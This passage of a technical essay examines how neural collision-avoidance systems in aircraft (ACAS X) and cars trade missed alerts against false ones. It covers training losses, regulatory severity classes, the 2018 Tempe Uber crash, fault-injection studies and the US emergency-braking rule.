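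Julian and colleagues replaced it in 2018 with an asymmetric loss, and Julian and Kochenderfer later gave a version of it in full. Let *e* be the network's score for an advisory minus the table's score, *a*\* the table's best advisory, *N* the number of advisories and *c* a scaling constant, here unrelated to compliance. For each advisory *a*, the loss is

$$
\ell =
\begin{cases}
e^2 & a \neq a^*,\ e < 0 \\
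e^2 & a = a^*,\ e \ge 0 \\
c\,(e^2 + |e|) & a \neq a^*,\ e \ge 0 \\
c\,(N-1)(e^2 + |e|) & a = a^*,\ e < 0
\end{cases}
$$

They set *c* to 40. In the first two cases, the error widens the lead of the best advisory, so it cannot change the choice. In the other two, the error narrows the lead and may reverse it. The factor *N* − 1 compensates for each state having one best advisory and *N* − 1 others. The table below gives the loss for an error of 0.5.

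| Error of 0.5 | Could it change the advisory? | Loss with five turn advisories | Loss with nine vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advisory scored too high | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another advisory scored too low | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another advisory scored too high | Yes | 30 | 30 |
| Best advisory scored too low | Yes | 120 | 240 |

The term |*e*| matters most when the error is small. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero with the error. At an error of 0.01, the slope in the third case is 40.8, but it would be 0.8 without |*e*|. Training would then largely stop correcting small errors, even though they can still swap the order of two advisories with similar scores.

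Julian and colleagues measured the effect with confusion matrices. Each row covers the states where the table gives one advisory and shows the share of those states that the network assigns to each of the five advisories. These matrices are the source of the earlier figures for turn advisories, of which the network kept 72–74% with the squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. The researchers' 2018 description of the loss mentions the multiplying factors but not the |*e*| term, so these results do not test the exact formula above.

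A row's headline percentage doesn't show what the network advised in the remaining states. Suppose two networks each keep 92% of strong left turns. In the other 8%, the first advises a weak left turn and the second advises clear of conflict. The first network only advises too gentle a turn in those states, while the second drops or misses an alert.

The loss does not rank these errors either. Suppose the table scores clear of conflict at −2 and weak left at −3, and the network outputs −2.6 and −2.4, an error of 0.6 on each. The network issues a needless alert, and the loss for the two scores is 192. In a state where the table's two scores are swapped, the same errors produce a missed or dropped alert, and the loss is again 192. A switch from strong left to strong right would also give a loss of 192 if the scores were equally close. The penalty for ending an alert early does treat a dropped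 alert as worse, but it affects the scores and is not part of the loss.

The loss reflects severity indirectly, through the gaps between scores. Where silence would be disastrous, the table should score it far below the best alert. If the gap is 20, the network chooses silence only if its errors in the two scores add up to more than 20. With five turn advisories, that mistake produces a loss of at least 14,000, however the errors are split between the two scores. If the gap is 1, the minimum is 80, so training penalizes the largest mistakes most heavily.

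This protection is weaker when errors repeat, because each score is calculated on the assumption that the best advisories will follow. A small gap therefore means only that one second of wrong advice does little harm if the controller then recovers. A network that stays in a faulty region repeats the error, and the total harm can be much greater than any single gap indicates.

Training the network only to pick the correct advisory would not solve the problem. Christensen and colleagues did this with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct advisory. If that probability is 60%, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 40% goes to a slightly weaker turn or to "clear of conflict".

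### Training a detector on the risk of each error

Designers can rank errors by calculating how much each would raise the risk of a collision. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* for a different component, a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images. A controller loosely based on ACAS X then chose climbs and descents. If the network missed the intruder, the controller acted as if no other aircraft were there and failed to alert.

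The researchers first calculated the expected future cost of each encounter state in two cases, one where the network detects the intruder at that moment and one where it misses it. Call these costs *Q*(detected) and *Q*(missed). If the network reports an aircraft with confidence *q*, the risk is

$$\rho = q\,Q(\text{detected}) + (1-q)\,Q(\text{missed})$$

They added a multiple of this risk to the ordinary training loss. The slope of ρ with respect to *q* is *Q*(detected) − *Q*(missed), so the added term pushes the confidence up most strongly where a detection would help most. It has almost no effect when the intruder is so close that a collision will happen whether or not it is detected.

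The second change was to the training images. The baseline network learned from 10,000 simulated images with the intruder placed uniformly across the camera's view. For the risk-driven version, the researchers generated more images of states where the two costs differed greatly. The difference was largest when there was just enough time to avoid a collision if the network saw the intruder.

They tested each design on 1,000 simulated encounters, training the network three times for each.

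| Training method | NMACs compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Risk term in the loss only | Slightly fewer |
| Risk-driven images only | 33% fewer |
| Both | 37% fewer |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of images. In one published encounter, the risk-trained network detected the intruder earlier and more often than the baseline, and the controller avoided the near mid-air collision (NMAC).

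The 37% covers only one direction of failure. Corso and colleagues left false detections out of the risk calculation because they reasoned that these make the system less efficient but do not affect the risk of a collision. Every encounter in the test would have ended in an NMAC without action, so a needless manoeuvre could not turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, and the extra detections could only help. By the cost rule above, even a 1% chance of inducing an NMAC can raise the best alert threshold about tenfold. The test also defined an NMAC as 100 m horizontally by 50 m vertically (about 330 ft by 160 ft), which is smaller horizontally and larger vertically than the standard definition, and both aircraft flew straight until the controller intervened.

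The method can handle errors in both directions if the risk calculation includes them. In a simpler test, the researchers used a network to estimate the tilt of a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. Overestimating the tilt still made the motor push the right way, but underestimating it could make the motor push too weakly or not at all. With the risk term, the average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. A similar calculation for an advisory network could weight each wrong advisory by how much it lowers the score, and include the NMACs that needless alerts induce.

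### The severity that regulators assign

Aviation regulators classify failures by their effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. More severe failures have to be rarer, and software that could cause them has to be developed more rigorously. EASA's *AMC 20-15 Airworthiness Certification Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2011) and the FAA's guidance set the same numerical limits for an installed system.

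| Failure | Limit per flight hour near airports | Limit per flight hour en route |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not perform its function | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| No advisory when one is due, and no failure indication | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| An advisory with incorrect guidance | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| An advisory when none is due | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row is a limit on poor reliability in general. The regulators tolerate a loss of the function ten to a hundred times as often as any of the other failures. But they set the same limit for an unannounced missing advisory as for one that points the wrong way.

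The limits look less strict when expressed per encounter. The FAA lets applicants assume that another aircraft could pose a threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. If the limit on missing advisories takes this frequency into account, the system may be silently out of action in one encounter in 1,000 near airports and one in 500 en route, even though the en-route limit is ten times stricter per hour.

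In the severity classes Maggard lists for ACAS Xa equipment, the FAA rates missing and incorrect advisories as hazardous and false advisories one step lower, as major. Earlier equipment standards listed only one failure, the loss of the function, and did not mention missing advisories. Maggard found that applicants and even some FAA certification offices still wrongly rated an unannounced loss as minor or as having no effect on safety. Pilots' lookout and air traffic control can justify a higher probability of failure than is usual for the class, but they cannot lower the class to minor.

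Eurocopter, the helicopter manufacturer, objected to EASA's draft. It asked how a misleading advisory could be hazardous when the permitted probability was so high, and why a false alert had the same limit although it was less critical. EASA answered in *AMC-20 Amendment 8* (2011) that its figures covered the whole installation, including sensors, whereas the severity class applied only to the collision-avoidance equipment. It agreed that the two failures differed in criticality, but kept the shared limit because frequent false alerts would reduce crews' confidence in the system. EASA was in effect treating lost trust as a safety risk, much as in the compliance calculation above.

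The limit on false alerts does not apply to most needless ones. EASA defines a false alert as an advisory issued when the conditions for an advisory do not exist. An airliner climbing to level off safely below another may meet those conditions, in which case the alert is needless but not false. A network that issues an alert where its table gives none comes closer to the definition, if regulators accept the table as the specification.

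### Does a lost function only restore the old risk?

A common explanation for treating a lost function more leniently than misleading advice is that the loss returns the crew to the risk they had before the equipment existed, while misleading advice can create a collision. For example, suppose that one in 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. If the equipment fails and the crew know it, 1,000 encounters produce one NMAC. If it instead gives wrong-way advisories in all 1,000, and each encounter then has a 20% chance of ending in an NMAC, the result is about 200.

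For equipment that only informs the crew, misleading information can be classified as more serious than loss of function. A draft of the FAA's *TSO-C195c*, a standard for cockpit displays that help pilots spot traffic, classifies hazardously misleading information as major and loss of the basic function as minor, since a pilot with a blank display can still look outside. EASA's *ETSO-C118a* (2018) also classifies misleading information as major for TCAS I, a simpler system that warns of traffic but gives no escape manoeuvre. An incorrect resolution advisory is classified one step higher, which makes sense because crews have to act on it.

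For resolution advisories, the explanation justifies only the treatment of a loss that the crew know about. Severity classes describe the effect of a failure once it occurs, and an advisory counts as missing only if a threat is present. In such an encounter, a missing advisory can lead to a collision, and a wrong-way advisory can do no worse. Wrong-way advice is more dangerous overall because it adds risk to the many encounters that would have been safe without it. Severity classes do not capture this added risk, so it appears only when total risk is compared.

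Crews who rely on a system that fails silently may be worse off than crews who have none. In an invented example, 1,000 pairs of aircraft are heading for an NMAC, and crews without equipment prevent 500 of them by looking out. If crews with equipment look out less and prevent only 300 when it fails silently, 700 NMACs occur instead of 500. The risk can exceed that of flying without equipment because the crews don't know that they need to look out as carefully as they did before they had it.

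The 2006 collision over Brazil between a Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet, both with conventional equipment, made the FAA more concerned about collision-avoidance systems that stop working without alerting the crew. According to Maggard, the Embraer's crew did not recognise that their transponder and TCAS were not operating. Neither aircraft received an advisory before they met head-on. Everyone on the Boeing died, while the Embraer landed safely. The Boeing was also unprotected, because TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. A clear warning would have given the Embraer's crew a chance to restore the transponder.

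Reliance on the collision-avoidance controller is greatest once an alert has begun. By then the pilot has left the planned flight path, the air traffic controller has stopped giving separation instructions, and the other aircraft's system may have chosen its direction to match. If the collision-avoidance controller then wrongly returns to clear of conflict, it in effect signals that the danger has passed, and the crew may turn back towards the intruder. This error can be as dangerous as an instruction to steer the wrong way.

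Losing the collision-avoidance system can be more serious on an uncrewed aircraft, even when the failure is announced. The FAA tolerates failures in crewed aircraft partly because the pilot can see and avoid traffic. A remote pilot cannot look out of the window, so fewer defences remain when the system fails. Failure limits that suit an airliner may therefore be too loose for an aircraft with ACAS Xu.

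A neural network's errors normally fall under the regulators' stricter limit, because ordinary fault detection may not detect them. When a network wrongly gives clear of conflict, its processor, memory and sensors may all be working as designed. The hourly limits also give the network's designer little help, because the FAA asks for Level B software development but sets no acceptable error rate for the software. The FAA also requires every manufacturer to implement the same TCAS II logic exactly, because coordination between aircraft depends on it. If regulators applied that rule to networks, two manufacturers could not each train their own, even if both networks had low error rates.

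A designer could try to turn undetected errors into announced ones by adding a monitor that recognises states where the network is unreliable and warns the crew that collision avoidance is unavailable. The warning would help most before an encounter begins, while the crew can still ask air traffic control for more separation. If it came ten seconds before the aircraft meet, the crew could do little more than look for the other aircraft and try to avoid it.

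## Missed braking and false braking in road vehicles

Collision-avoidance systems in cars involve the same trade-off between missed and needless alerts. Millions of these systems are already in service, and they have an accident record, which neural aircraft controllers lack. Their designs differ too much from ACAS X for that record to show how often an aircraft network would fail, but it does show what happens when engineers reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other.

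### From detection to braking

Forward collision warning uses a sound and a light to alert the driver to an imminent crash. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, requires all three functions.

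An aircraft learns an intruder's height from the intruder's transponder, but a car has to detect what is ahead using cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Neural networks are mainly used at this stage, to find and label objects in the sensor data and estimate where they are. In a typical design, simpler software then divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time is too short. Some networks also estimate the path the car should take. The one in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, does this along with estimating the lanes and the position of the car ahead.

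If the network misses a pedestrian or places her in the next lane, the software has no reason to brake. If it overestimates her distance, the car brakes late. If it mistakes a shadow or a metal plate for an obstacle, the car may brake unnecessarily. A designer can reduce false braking by requiring several detections in a row before the car brakes, but then the car also brakes later for real obstacles.

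### One second at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 m every second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 13.8 m to stop. A one-second delay in braking therefore doubles the stopping distance.

Suppose a stationary obstacle is *D* = 15 m ahead when braking should begin. If the brakes come on *t* seconds late and reach full force at once, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

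where *v* is the initial speed and *a* the deceleration.

| Delay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 1.2 m short |
| 0.25 s | Impact at 20 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Impact at 32 km/h |
| 0.75 s | Impact at 41 km/h |
| 1 s | Impact at 48 km/h |

The car's margin for delay is less than a tenth of a second, compared with about four seconds for an aircraft in the lowest TCAS II band. Overestimating distance also delays braking. If the network overestimates every distance by 20%, the car starts braking 12.5 m from the obstacle instead of 15 m, and hits it at 15 km/h.

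False braking mainly endangers the people behind. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² for one second for no reason and then holds its lower speed. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by 10.5 m, so a driver following 10 m behind hits the car. If the car brakes at only 2.45 m/s² (0.25 g), the gap shrinks by about 3.7 m. If it brakes hard until it stops, the driver behind needs a gap of almost 21 m. As with aircraft, the harm depends heavily on how long the error lasts.

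### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The timeline below summarizes data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

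| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
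| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the system kept tracking her until the crash. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. The software also assumed that an object it classified as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

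These errors used up most of the available time. When the software first predicted that she would travel along the next lane, the car was 243 ft (74 m) from the point of impact. A constant deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², much gentler than emergency braking, would have stopped it within that distance.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a measure against false alarms delayed its response. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it feared the system would make extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist.

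After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the system began suppressing braking. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at that moment, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. But the system limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only modestly, unless the slower approach had given her time to walk clear.

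Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She looked down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

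The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit.

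After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own system was driving.

### Two standards for two kinds of failure

Carmakers analyse such failures under two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Analysts pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

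- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 (almost never occurs) to E4 (occurs on almost every drive)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers or others involved could avoid the harm)

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. If none of the ratings' digits is zero, a sum of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Lower sums, or a zero on any scale, require only ordinary quality management.

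Controllability has no direct counterpart in the aviation severity classes. It can lower the rating for missed braking, because an attentive driver can still brake if emergency braking fails to act. The standard allows C0 for the loss of some driver-assistance functions if the car remains safe to drive without them. The ratings below are invented to show how much the result depends on the controllability judgement.

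| Failure | Who is driving | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hard braking with a car close behind | Attentive driver | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| No braking for a pedestrian | Attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C0 | None |
| False hard braking with a car close behind | Nobody | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| No braking for a pedestrian | Nobody | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

When a car has a driver, false braking receives a stricter rating than missed braking, even though missed braking can do more harm. In a driverless car, missed braking receives the stricter rating. The rating for false braking is the same in both cases because the danger comes from the car behind, whose driver has the same control either way.

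ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. These can come from a gap in the specification, a limit of the sensors or algorithms, or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a metal plate misclassified by radar as an obstacle. They sort scenarios into hazardous or not hazardous and known or unknown, then try to reduce both the known and unknown hazardous ones.

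The Tempe crash fits this second standard better. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software's treatment of people outside crosswalks was a gap in the specification, and an inattentive operator was foreseeable. A neural aircraft controller that wrongly issues a clear-of-conflict advisory while its hardware works normally would also fit this standard.

### Memory faults in a driving network

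A neural network can also fail because of a fault in the memory that holds its weights, which ISO 26262 covers. Radiation or low voltage can flip a stored bit. Common error-correcting memory repairs single flips but not double ones, and an unrepaired weight affects every calculation that uses it until the system reloads it.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues simulated double bit flips in openpilot's network. They searched for the flips that would most distort the car's planned path and introduced them at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the one ahead.

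| Simulated condition | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random flips at random times | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Strongest earlier method | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Targeted flips at dangerous moments | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

They reported 29.56 times more hazard-causing faults than the strongest earlier method found. This is the ratio of the summed hazard rates, 118.25% to 4%, so it compares how often hazards followed, not how many different faults the search found.

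Random flips did almost no harm, so the high rates describe a worst case, not the risk from ordinary memory errors. But random testing could easily miss the few harmful flips, as random simulation missed most of the faults in the ACAS Xu networks. The targeted faults also caused hazards in a newer version of openpilot with a redesigned network. In both versions, Zhao and colleagues chose faults that made the car accelerate or steer wrongly, so they did not directly measure how often a memory fault would cause missed or false braking.

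### Do carmakers treat false braking as worse?

Uber accepted a greater risk of missed braking to reduce false braking, and it justified the choice by relying on the operator to intervene. Two facts about production systems suggest similar caution about false braking, though there are other possible explanations. The Volvo system in the Tempe car could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which also limits the harm if the pedestrian is not there. And under a voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016, a system could qualify by slowing the car by only 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

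The claim that the industry generally ranks false braking as worse than missed braking is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it in published hazard analyses, partly because carmakers seldom release their ratings. Zhao and colleagues based the timing of their faults on a short example produced with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that identifies when a control action becomes unsafe. The example lists accelerating when the car is closing on another less than about 2.5 seconds ahead, and steering towards a lane boundary that is already close, but it includes neither missed nor false braking.

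Such a ranking holds only if the driver is watching the road. At Tempe the operator spent about a third of the driving time looking down, so an analysis that assumed constant attention would have badly underestimated the danger of missed braking. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would stop paying attention. It also found that the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

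The justification disappears when nobody is driving. In 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. If such a car had no pedal and failed to brake, even an alert passenger could not step in by pressing one.

### The US emergency-braking rule

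The US rule, known as FMVSS 127, gives far more attention to missed braking. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text of the rule, requires the car to warn the driver and then avoid any contact in these tests:

| Vehicle ahead | Test speed without the driver braking | Test speed with the driver braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
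| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, starting 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests with driver braking, the brake pedal is pressed about one second after the warning. The car must also avoid a pedestrian mannequin in daylight and darkness. Outside these tests, automatic braking must work at up to 145 km/h to avoid other vehicles and up to 73 km/h (about 45 mph) to avoid pedestrians.

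The requirements include only two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between parked cars. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. By the earlier calculation, one second of false braking just below that limit would close the gap to the car behind by about 3.7 m. The requirements set no maximum rate of false braking per mile, so a car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly in other situations.

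Tests for missed braking can make false braking harder to avoid when they require cars to stop from higher speeds. To stop from speed *v* at deceleration *a*, a car must start braking when the time to collision is *v*/(2*a*). At 7 m/s², that is 1.0 second at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 80 km/h. At higher speeds the system must therefore decide earlier and from further away, when it has less evidence that the obstacle is real and the driver has had less chance to respond.

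Carmakers have opposed the rule partly on these grounds. Automotive Fleet reported that their trade association argued the rule would lead to more rear-end collisions. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the association petitioned NHTSA in June 2024, obtained only small changes that November and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

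On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which could help test the carmakers' argument. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk.

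### Defects and crashes on the road

Defect investigations cover both false and missed braking. NHTSA investigated about 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 after drivers complained of false braking, and Automotive Fleet lists similar complaints about Honda and Mazda models. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, after two fatal crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles.

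Companies have also recalled automated cars for both errors. In 2025, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking after motorcyclists hit two of its test cars from behind. The same year, Waymo recalled about 1,200 driverless cars that could fail to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. Removing the driver thus makes missed braking more serious, and false braking is still dangerous.

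Complaints and recalls are a poor guide to whether missed or false braking is more common, because drivers notice when a car brakes on an empty road. When emergency braking fails to act but the driver brakes in time, nobody may realise that it failed. If the car crashes instead, investigators may blame the driver. Aviation data have the same bias, because analysts count advisories from the messages they leave, and a missed advisory leaves none.

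Crash records show that emergency braking prevents many collisions despite these faults. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimated in 2020 that emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes. In 2022 the institute estimated that systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 25–27%. Expressed as risk ratios, the measure used for aircraft, these reductions are about 0.5 and 0.74, although they are based on crashes rather than near misses.

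The 50% figure may not include the harm from false braking. If a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind, a study that counts only how often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead would leave that crash out. A full estimate would subtract such crashes from the ones prevented, just as an aircraft risk ratio includes induced NMACs.

Automatic braking is now nearly universal on new cars in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that the last of the 20 carmakers had met the voluntary pledge, which now covers vehicles of up to 10,000 lb. Many current systems perform far better than the pledge requires. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its stricter rule would save at least 362 more lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, mostly for software. The difficulties with 2025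 models suggest that carmakers will need longer to achieve the projected benefits than the agency expected.
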